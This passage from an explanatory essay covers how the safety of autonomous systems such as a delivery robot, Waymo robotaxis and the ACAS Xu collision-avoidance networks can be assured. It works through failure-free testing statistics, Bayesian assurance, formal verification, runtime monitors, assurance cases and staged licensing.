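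In the same year Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. If an engineer knows little about a system except that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another m hours without failing is roughly

n / (n + m)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an engineer can claim only a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To claim a 95% chance, the engineer would need 19,000 failure-free hours.

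Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving round the clock at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, demonstrating the improvement would take about 5 billion miles, because testers would have to distinguish about 43 deaths from the 54 expected of human drivers.

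Waymo has now driven about this distance, which seemed out of reach in 2016. Its figures published in September cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June (Waymo, 2026). The company was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it probably passed 275 million in early July.

Those miles included at least one death, however. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes deaths that the driver didn't cause. With one death in the count, the same test requires 435 million miles, and with two it requires 578 million.

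The national rate is also a poor standard for these cars. It includes country roads and freeways, while nearly all of Waymo's driving is on city streets. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, whereas a fleet's record includes the whole crash even if the fleet owned only one of the two cars.

### What driverless fleets have shown

For less severe crashes, Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The approximate totals below are calculated from its published percentages.

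| In 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Crashes with any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |

Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with a standard method for counts of rare events. For the totals above, this method gives a reduction of between 85% and 99% for serious crashes, and between 79% and 85% for crashes with any injury. The first interval is wider because it is based on only three crashes. Both intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the figures for human drivers.

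The result for a single city can be much weaker evidence than it looks. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance on average, with a 15% chance of having none. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, but human drivers would have had about ten there, so luck is a very unlikely explanation for that result.

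The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. They had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected. Waymo has fewer rear-end crashes per mile than human drivers, but they make up about 48% of its total, compared with 17% of the human total, because Waymo reduced other types by more. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same pattern at 56.7 million miles. Its 95% interval for the reduction in airbag crashes at junctions was 76% to 98%.

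*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company operating driverless cars in the United States. The comparison doesn't require mileage, which some of these companies don't publish, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo chose the methods and did the calculations, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the government and publishes its data so that others can check the calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has done its own study. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, than human drivers had.

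To make the records comparable, the IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 public-road crashes they examined across all companies, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. If they had judged twice as many of Waymo's crashes reportable, the reduction would have been 36% instead of 68%. The results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

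Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics also object to comparing Waymo's new cars, full of costly sensors, with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The result might then mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Waymo conducted that study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is not fully independent.

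Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car. It adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

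The human injury figures also include an estimate of unreported crashes, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main result doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo has not adjusted the comparison for time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow.

These studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets. They don't settle the question of deaths, which Waymo doesn't report separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. They also provide little evidence about freeways, which Waymo leaves out of the comparison, or about other companies' cars. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary figures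 can serve as publicity and make unusual failures seem less important.

### Adding what was known beforehand

Bayesian inference includes what engineers knew about a system before its first trip, which the zero-failure formula leaves out. An assessor first assigns probabilities, called the prior, to the possible failure rates, then updates those probabilities according to how well each rate fits the record. But when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a precise probability for every possible rate.

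*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. Many priors fit that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

For the delivery robot, suppose an assessor is 90% sure before any crossings that it fails at no more than 1 in 100,000. The claim to check is still that it fails at fewer than 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior places the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the rate in that range that makes a clean record least likely. It places the other 10% at 1 in 10,000, the rate that makes a clean record most likely while still breaking the claim. After 8,300 clean crossings:

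1. A robot that fails at 1 in 100,000 would have had a 92% chance of this record. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.828.
2. A robot that fails at 1 in 10,000 would have had a 43.6% chance. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.044.
3. The assessor's confidence in the claim is 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044), or 95%.

This takes less than a third of the 29,956 crossings in the zero-failure test. An assessor who starts out less sure needs many more.

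| Initial confidence in the goal | Clean crossings for the robot | Death-free miles for a car |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 | 69 million |
| 50% | 32,700 | 273 million |
| 10% | 57,100 | 476 million |

The last column applies the same method to Kalra and Paddock's problem, with the goal of a car 100 times safer than a human driver. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. One who starts at 90% needs 69 million, but those miles raise confidence only to 95%. The assessor has most of that confidence before the driving starts, and 90% is a high starting point for a car that hasn't yet driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, and from how often similar systems have proved sound in the past.

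Failures also greatly increase the mileage that the conservative method requires. With 43 deaths, it needs 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below the human one, while the classical calculation needs about 5 billion. This is because the conservative method allows for the possibility that the assessor's 90% confidence was entirely belief in a nearly perfect car, for which even one death would be extremely unlikely. Zhao and colleagues show that the most pessimistic prior for one measure, such as the average failure rate, can be too optimistic for another, so the prior has to be chosen for the measure being assessed.

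### Extrapolating from a trend

Developers usually fix failures as they find them, so they may want to project how the system will improve. The Department of Defense recommends plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time and fitting a reliability growth curve to them. Developers can use the curve to see whether a project is falling behind and to estimate when the system will be reliable enough.

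A common model assumes that total failures grow as a power of the number of trials:

N = a nᵇ

If b is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. Suppose an early version of the delivery robot has 100 failures in its first 10,000 crossings and 50 in the next 10,000. Doubling the crossings multiplied total failures by 1.5, so b is 0.585. The current failure rate is bN/n, or about 1 in 228. If the trend continues, the robot will reach 1 in 500 after about 133,000 total crossings.

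Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted growth models to 51 months of data on Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over from the software. The models forecast the trend well enough to help plan future testing, but Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue against using them to judge safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car detects a danger. As the software improves, drivers may also pay less attention and take over less often, which would make the software look better than it is.

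They also object more generally that a falling failure rate doesn't mean every update is an improvement. If the next version of the robot fails at 1 crossing in 50, the curve will still predict 1 in 228 until the new failures start to appear. The Department of Defense adds that most growth models don't allow for changes in the environment. A fleet tested from winter into summer would seem to improve even if nobody changed its software.

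### When the trials are not independent

All these calculations are too optimistic when failures come in clusters. Suppose testers collect 30,000 clean crossings by making 100 on each of 300 evenings. If failures depend entirely on the evening, so that all the crossings on a given evening fail or all succeed, the testers really have 300 trials. Those support a limit of about 1 bad evening in 100, instead of 1 bad crossing in 10,000. The correct limit will usually lie between these two, but clusters do occur, as when seven Waymo cars drove into roadworks on one day.

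*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases. The assessor also states the probability that one failure makes the next more or less likely, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with that.

The record also needs enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a car's planned move. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that an assessor whose log doesn't separate these two kinds of failure can become dangerously overconfident even while trying to be cautious. Sorting the failures is difficult because, once the monitor has braked, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

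### When the software or the city changes

A clean record applies only to the software version that produced it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires some road testing of every version. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions. The company defends this as normal in vehicle safety research, and points out that dividing the miles would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions.

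This matters more for rarer outcomes. Suppose a company released a new version every month and drove each one 17 million miles, roughly Waymo's recent monthly mileage. At Waymo's average rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes a month. An update that doubled the rate would raise that to about 23, which the company would probably notice within the month. But even at the national death rate for human driving, 17 million miles a month would result in only about one death every five months, so the company would replace each version long before it could learn that version's death rate.

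Evidence from an old version still has some value if engineers have good reason to think the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much value it has when a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor was 90% sure at the start that it met the goal. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
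|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of only 1% about whether the new version is as good as the first adds 19 million miles to the driving required. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the new version needs more driving than the first one did. This seems absurd, but it happens because the assessor was 90% sure that the first version met the goal and has no such direct belief about the second, only that it is probably no worse than the first. Engineers could restore that belief, and avoid much of the driving, by verifying the new version as thoroughly as the old one.

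Companies can also limit the risk while they gather evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release vehicles in stages, with each stage depending on how much safe driving came before it. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a simple example. After 19 million miles without a failure, an assessor can be about 95% confident that the next million will also be failure-free, so the company drives that million before asking to drive more. This does not establish a very low failure rate in advance, but it keeps the number of miles driven at each stage in proportion to the evidence.

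### If nobody knows the operational profile

Sparrow and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to know an autonomous system's operational profile, which all these calculations depend on. If they are right, 30,000 crossings without a failure show only how the robot behaves in whatever mixture of conditions the testers chose.

People can sample from a distribution without being able to describe it. A pollster who draws names at random from the electoral roll doesn't need to know the voters' ages. Similarly, a taxi service that accepts passengers' ordinary requests encounters traffic, weather and odd behaviour roughly in proportion to how often they occur in its service area. Waymo's injury figures are therefore informative even though nobody has listed every situation its cars met.

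Testers can also set a separate failure-rate limit for each condition. If the robot fails at fewer than 1 in 500 crossings on dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights, its average stays below 1 in 500 whatever the mix of these conditions. Testers then don't need to know how often each condition occurs, but they must still identify which conditions matter, because a factor missing from the list can vary within each condition and change the failure rate.

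Neither reply helps much before a system's first release, when there is no ordinary use to sample. Both are weakest for military systems, because years of peacetime operation may not resemble a war and an enemy will look for the conditions in which the system fails. Sparrow and colleagues point out that armed forces already accept explosives whose chance of catastrophic failure, less than 1 in 1 million, is too low to confirm by testing. The armed forces rely instead on analysis of how the explosives could fail. Sparrow and colleagues want a similar argument for autonomous systems that draws on all the available evidence.

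## What can be assured beyond what testing covers?

Engineers have a delivery robot's design as well as its record of crossings. They can sometimes use the design to prove that the robot cannot take a certain bad action. They can also fit a simple device that intervenes before the robot exceeds a limit, and set out everything they know as an argument for others to challenge. This work can replace a lot of test driving, but it relies on assumptions about the world that somebody still has to check.

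### Proving what a controller will do

In formal verification, engineers write a property in mathematical form and show that it holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. For a neural network f, the property usually has the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For the delivery robot, X might be every car within 60 metres that is approaching at 10 metres per second or more, and Y the single action "wait".

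There are infinitely many such inputs, so verification software calculates bounds on the output instead of trying each one. Suppose part of a network calculates the same number, between 0 and 1, in two places and subtracts one from the other, so the answer is always 0. A simple calculation treats the two numbers as unrelated and finds only that the answer lies between −1 and 1. If engineers split the input range in half and bound each half, the bounds narrow to −0.5 and 0.5. With ten pieces, they narrow to −0.1 and 0.1. For a network with five inputs, ten pieces per input make 100,000 cases. The best tools calculate tighter bounds and split the range only where necessary, but the number of cases is still the main reason that large networks are hard to verify.

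### A collision-avoidance controller

ACAS Xu tells an uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. It belongs to the same family as the system for pilots that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. Its designers first stored its rules in lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too much for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposed replacement, a set of 45 small neural networks that take up about 3 megabytes. Once a second, one of the networks selects one of five instructions: carry on, turn gently left, turn gently right, turn sharply left, or turn sharply right.

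Most researchers who studied these networks proved properties of single decisions, such as that the system orders a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that such properties don't show that the two aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds to the order and what the system orders next. They therefore tried to prove that no encounter could end in a near-collision, which they defined as two aircraft at the same height within 500 feet of each other.

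Their model favours the system. The other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows every instruction exactly and at once. They also round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them, so that the number of possible inputs is finite. The method then works backwards:

1. Divide all the near-collisions into about 1.27 million small groups, by position, speed, heading and last instruction.
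2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier positions, and keep only the ones where they would really have given that instruction.
4. Repeat until no earlier positions are left, which proves that the group is unreachable, or until the trail leads back to a start outside the system's range of about 10 nautical miles.

Within a minute, Bak and Tran had traced some near-collisions back to the start of the encounter. They replayed these encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the near-collisions still happened. In one, the protected aircraft was already moving clear when the system turned it back into the other aircraft's path.

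They then restricted the protected aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system was safe in that range. At 964 feet per second, they found another near-collision using the original networks. They thus found a failure envelope by proof instead of by trials. Random simulation was much less effective. When the aircraft were also changing height relative to each other, 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch.

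The positive result applies only to the rounded system, so it would cover a real aircraft only if the designers built the same rounding into its software. The model leaves out sensor errors, pilot delay and an intruder that turns. It also checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would pass through the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, possibly between two checks. Bak and Tran note that a known method of enlarging the danger zone would solve this problem. The near-collisions don't depend on favourable assumptions in the same way, because a system that fails even with perfect sensors needs repair. However, they concern an early prototype, not the current system.

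### How large a network can engineers verify in 2026?

What verification tools can assure depends on whether they check a network alone or together with the machine it controls. For networks alone, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems with networks of up to 138 million parameters, compared with 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The tools attempted problems of this size, but a tool may run out of time on many of them. For the largest network, the tools only had to check whether small changes to one or more pixels could change its label for a picture. For harder designs, the organisers used smaller versions, such as image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters.

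Verification tools can have faults, so the competition includes problems with hidden counterexamples and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, compared with the 10 it awards for a correct one.

Networks that control a moving machine have to be much smaller. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 such problems, in which no network had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. All four proved that a car with automatic cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows suddenly. None could prove that a docking spacecraft stays within its speed limit over the full range of starting positions. The tools solved almost exactly the same problems as in 2025, although one had become much faster.

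One problem from 2026 uses VerticalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu that orders climbs and descents. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had reported a safety proof for VerticalCAS under the paper's own assumptions. In the 2026 problem, one aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and is descending towards it. The tools checked whether the two stay more than 100 feet apart vertically over the next ten seconds.

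| Starting descent | Pilot always responds moderately | Pilot always responds in the worst permitted way |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 feet per second | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 feet per second | Violation found | Violation found |

Changing only the assumption about the pilot moves the boundary. A proof is therefore only as useful as the evidence for its assumptions, and the model may leave out relevant facts. Designers can't model aspects of the surroundings that they don't know about, as Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) observe in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a joint statement by specialists from industry, universities and government.

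### Perception has no formal specification

Both aircraft controllers receive a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so engineers can write down exactly which inputs matter. But nobody can write a formula for the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian, so X is undefined. Leahy and colleagues use the example of a rule to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian. Following it involves interpreting sensor signals, choosing an action and braking, and engineers describe each of these in different terms. They may be able to verify each part, but they have no standard way to use the result for one part when verifying the next.

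When engineers can prove something about an image network, it is usually robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture don't change its label. Robustness is a poor substitute for correctness, because a network that labelled every picture "car" would be perfectly robust. Farrell and colleagues describe errors that tests of small pixel changes wouldn't cover, such as a system that recognises a person in an advertisement on the side of a moving bus and concludes that a pedestrian is crossing the road. They add that the same kind of error can vary in severity. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign loses a few seconds, but one that mistakes it for a 30 mph sign may not slow down.

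Engineers can partly work around this by stating what they need from perception as an assumption. For example, they might prove that the robot never enters a gap shorter than seven seconds, provided that its software locates every vehicle within 120 metres to the nearest metre and measures each vehicle's speed to the nearest metre per second. The proof doesn't cover how the software interprets images, but it gives testers specific accuracy requirements to check.

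*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) reported that nobody could yet turn written standards into specifications that software can check. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues estimated that languages for specifying the components of autonomous systems were still 10 to 20 years away.

### The monitor, the switch and the fallback

Runtime assurance avoids the need to verify a complex controller. A simple, verified monitor watches the system and switches control to a safe fallback when the system is about to cross a limit.

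Suppose the limit is that the delivery robot must not roll off the kerb until it has clearance to cross. Ten times a second, the monitor reads the robot's speed and its distance from the kerb. If the robot has no clearance, the monitor cuts the motors and applies the brakes as soon as that distance falls to

d = vt + v²/(2a) + m

Here v is the robot's speed, 1.5 metres per second; t is the longest delay before the brakes act, 0.3 seconds; a is the deceleration the brakes can achieve, 1.5 metres per second squared on dry paving; and m is the largest possible error in the robot's position, 0.2 metres. The robot covers 0.45 metres before the brakes act and 0.75 metres while braking. With the position error added, the monitor has to switch 1.4 metres from the kerb.

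| Surface | Deceleration | Distance at which the monitor must switch | Where the robot stops if the monitor assumes dry paving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1.5 m/s² | 1.40 m | 0.20 m before the kerb |
| Wet | 0.75 m/s² | 2.15 m | 0.55 m into the road |
| Ice | 0.2 m/s² | 6.28 m | 4.68 m into the road |

The designer could use the figure for wet pavement all year. The robot would then sometimes brake earlier than necessary on dry days, but the monitor wouldn't have to recognise a wet pavement. Using the figure for ice would make the robot nearly useless on narrow pavements, so it is better to exclude ice from the operational design domain.

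The proof that this works takes a few lines of school mechanics and doesn't depend on the robot's neural network, so it holds however large or badly trained the network is. A monitor can therefore bound the behaviour of a component that nobody understands, but it doesn't make the component easier to understand. If the monitor stops the robot 40 times in a week at the same corner, its records show how often the controller was steering the robot off the pavement but not why. Programmers still need the controller's internal records to find the fault.

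### Monitors that need to see

The kerb monitor needs only a map, a position and a speed. It doesn't check whether the clearance to cross was correct, since that would require detecting vehicles. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which calls monitors "guards", regards this as the central difficulty. A monitor that keeps a drone inside a permitted block of airspace can use conventional navigation, so engineers can verify it fully. A monitor that checks a self-driving car's manoeuvres usually relies on the same AI-generated picture of the road as the car. If the AI has missed a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a manoeuvre that hits them.

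The makers of the delivery robot could give the guard its own radar and have it refuse clearance if anything moving will arrive within eight seconds. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 120 metres in that time, so the radar needs at least that range. The rule ignores stationary objects, because otherwise every parked car would block the robot, but this means it can miss a car that pulls out after the guard gives clearance. A car parked 10 metres away that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared reaches the robot in about three seconds, halfway through a six-second crossing.

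The failure rates of the robot's software and the guard can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. The software wrongly judges a crossing clear 1 time in 50 on wet nights. If the guard also misses 1 danger in 50, independently of the software, the robot fails at 1 crossing in 2,500. But heavy rain affects radar as well as cameras. If the guard misses half of the dangers that the cameras miss, the rate is 1 in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication naive, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret and nobody can feasibly test whether the errors are independent.

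A guard that doesn't use AI tends to be crude. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking had some effect against rear-end collisions but none against collisions from the side at junctions. Sudden braking is also unpleasant and sometimes dangerous. One proposed solution resembles the layers of protection at a nuclear power station. A second AI system, built differently from the first, intervenes gently and early, and a simple verified backup acts only if both have failed. Safety does not depend on the second system. If the main system gets into difficulty at 1 crossing in 100 and the second resolves 90% of these cases, the backup brakes hard at 1 crossing in 1,000, which people might tolerate.

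This design is sound for hazards that a simple backup can detect, but safety still depends on unverified AI for hazards the backup misses, such as a vehicle approaching from the side.

### A fallback has its own failure envelope

The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 was pulling over, a standard fallback after a collision. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is underneath the car, and the car had no sensors that could detect anyone there.

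This fallback could have had an excellent average success rate. Suppose a fleet pulls over 10,000 times, nearly always because of a flat tyre, a lost connection or a scraped bumper, and does harm twice, a rate of 1 in 5,000. If only ten of those occasions followed a collision with a pedestrian, and both cases of harm were among them, the rate after such a collision is 1 in 5. Engineers therefore need to map a fallback's failure envelope as they do the robot's, with separate figures for the conditions in which the system will use it.

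Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of training examples would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. That may be so, but engineers didn't need to foresee the exact event. They could have asked, for each fallback, what has to be true for it to be safe and how the system would know. For the delivery robot, the answers might be:

| Fallback | Safe if | It does harm if | How the robot could check |
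|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | It is on the pavement | It is in a traffic lane | Position on the map |
| Drive to the nearer kerb | Nothing is in front of it or underneath | Someone has fallen against it | Bumper switch, and unusual load on the motors |
| Ask a remote supervisor | There is time to answer | A car will arrive in four seconds | Predicted arrival time |

The designer has to choose a default for cases where none of the checks is conclusive, and every default will be wrong in some situation. After a collision with a person, staying put is probably the better default, because other drivers can usually avoid a stationary vehicle.

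Choosing a fallback is harder than detecting the need for one. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects weakened brakes in a vehicle. The vehicle could brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in easier conditions, but the monitor alone provides no basis for choosing. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work. If the drone loses its signal, it retraces its path and lands. When its developers analysed the system's hazards, including those of this return flight, the worst they found was that the drone could start a fire or an explosion.

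A fallback is at least easier to test than the whole robot. It consists of a few actions, and testers can trigger it as often as they like instead of waiting for something to go wrong.

### Setting out the argument

The makers of the robot now have a proof about braking, results from simulations and trials, and a list of hazards. An assurance case connects such material to the conclusion it is meant to support. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, a claim states a property of the system or its surroundings, and evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. The argument explains why the evidence establishes the lower-level claims, and why those together establish the top-level one.

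The top claim for the delivery robot could be "During its first year in the mapped district, the robot enters a road only in conditions where it fails at no more than 1 crossing in 500." A claim that "the robot stays within its envelope" would be too vague. Four lower claims might support the top claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It meets the limit on dry days, wet days and dry nights | 1,500 crossings without a failure in each | Most of them were on the same few streets |
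| It detects rain after dark before it reaches a road | Trials with a sprinkler | The sprinkler is heavier than drizzle |
| The monitor then keeps it off the road | The braking proof, and brake tests on wet paving | The tests used new tyres |
| Waiting on the pavement does no harm | Hazard analysis | It may block a wheelchair user's path |

The column of doubts matters as much as the evidence because it shows what to do next. For example, the makers could repeat the brake tests with worn tyres in an afternoon.

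Doubts also add up. If the makers are 95% confident in each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. To be 95% confident in the whole case, they would need nearly 99% confidence in each claim, assuming the argument itself is sound.

Bloomfield and Rushby think the people who write such a case should understand almost completely how the critical parts of the system work, what its hazards are, and how the design removes or reduces them. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they want to rely on simple guards wherever possible. Other engineers try to establish trust in the AI components directly, through careful choice of training data, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit, but consider that trust in AI perception doesn't yet amount to assurance.

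Waymo's injury record somewhat supports the second approach, since its cars depend on learned perception and have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the company gathered that evidence by driving hundreds of millions of miles, whereas an assurance case should justify confidence before the system is widely used.

### Looking for weak points

A convincing assurance case can still be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be indefeasible, meaning no new information would overturn its conclusion, and they want reviewers to argue against it.

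One way to check an assurance case is to suppose that every lower claim is true and look for a way the top claim could still be false. For example, the delivery robot might fail at 1 crossing in 20 in fog, but fog might be so rare that the average failure rate for dry days stays well below 1 in 500. All four lower claims would then be true, yet the robot would enter roads in conditions outside its envelope. The case needs a fifth claim, that the robot detects fog or that the district has none.

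Reviewers can also ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. A rain sensor that works properly might pass the sprinkler trial 99% of the time, but one that misses drizzle might still pass 95% of the time because the sprinkler produces a downpour. Passing the trial is therefore very weak evidence that the sensor detects drizzle.

Critics of assurance cases worry most about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The people who write a case usually work for the company seeking permission, and their task is to show that the system is safe. Suppose a good sensor passes each of a series of harder trials 90% of the time and a poor one passes 60% of the time. In 20 independent trials, a sensor passes 14 and fails 6. This result is 14 times more likely with a poor sensor than with a good one. If the makers dismiss the six failures as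 faulty trials and report only the 14 passes, the results appear to favour a good sensor by 292 to 1. This can happen without anyone lying, because each failure may have had a plausible excuse.

The remedy is to make someone other than the makers responsible for finding fault. The city could require the makers to register their trials in advance and report all of them. It could also pay an outside team to list doubts that the makers must answer in writing. To check the reviewers, the city could plant a few errors in a copy of the case, such as results from an old software version, and count how many the reviewers find.

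Researchers have no agreed way to combine different kinds of evidence. Farrell and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a proof and a set of trials give different levels of confidence, whether anyone can quantify the combined confidence, and whether two methods applied to different parts of a system check the same property. Until someone answers these questions, a single percentage for a whole assurance case is best treated as a rough guide to where the doubts lie.

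### Giving permission in steps

If the evidence before release can't settle how well a system perceives the world, the authorities can allow restricted use instead of banning it or allowing it everywhere. Societies have long done the same with people. Fisher and colleagues trace the certification of skill to twelfth-century craft guilds, and a learner today drives with an instructor before driving alone.

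Sparrow and colleagues propose evidence-based licensure for autonomous systems, in which a system's permission depends on the evidence gathered so far about its decisions. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes task-based certification, which approves a system for particular tasks instead of for everything it might do. Under both, permission can grow as evidence does. A city might license the delivery robot like this:

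| Step | Permission | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry days, with an attendant walking beside it | The braking proof, simulations and track tests |
| 2 | Dry days, with a remote supervisor | 1,500 crossings without a failure at step 1 |
| 3 | Wet days and dry nights, with an attendant | 1,500 more at step 2, and track tests in rain and darkness |
| 4 | All three conditions, with a remote supervisor | 1,500 without a failure on wet days and 1,500 on dry nights |

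Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related idea for conventional systems, which they call bootstrapping. An aircraft type may fly for a billion hours over its lifetime, but only about 100,000 in its first year. If engineers already have strong reasons to believe that the software is free of dangerous faults, about 10,000 hours of testing can justify the first year of flight, and operation in that year then helps to justify the second. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with AI components may not qualify, because engineers lack those strong reasons at the start.

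Bootstrapping extends permission over time in the same conditions, while steps 3 and 4 extend it to new conditions. This is riskier, since a thousand dry days of operation provide little evidence of how a robot will perform in darkness. The comparison with human drivers is misleading here, because nobody can assume that a robot that recognises pedestrians in sunshine will also recognise them in the rain. An examiner can reasonably assume this of a person after watching them drive for 40 minutes in sunshine, because people's eyesight and common sense are broadly alike. Identical robots can, however, share one licence, so the crossings of a whole fleet count towards the next step, though an updated version is in effect a new candidate.

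Permission also has to be easy to withdraw, and a licence should state in advance what evidence of a repair is required before the system can return to service. Such a rule might have kept Waymo's cars off freeways after the June software update, which failed to stop them from entering closed roadworks.

People on the street bear some of the risk while the evidence accumulates, but the early steps limit it. If the robot failed at 1 in 50 crossings on dry days, it would first fail after about 50 crossings on average, with an attendant there to stop it. The steps protect much less against rare failures. A robot that would roll in front of an unlit cyclist once in 50,000 crossings has an 89% chance of completing all 6,000 crossings in the table without doing so. The city would have to keep counting failures long after the last step to detect the problem.

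## Can AI agents be measured in the same way?

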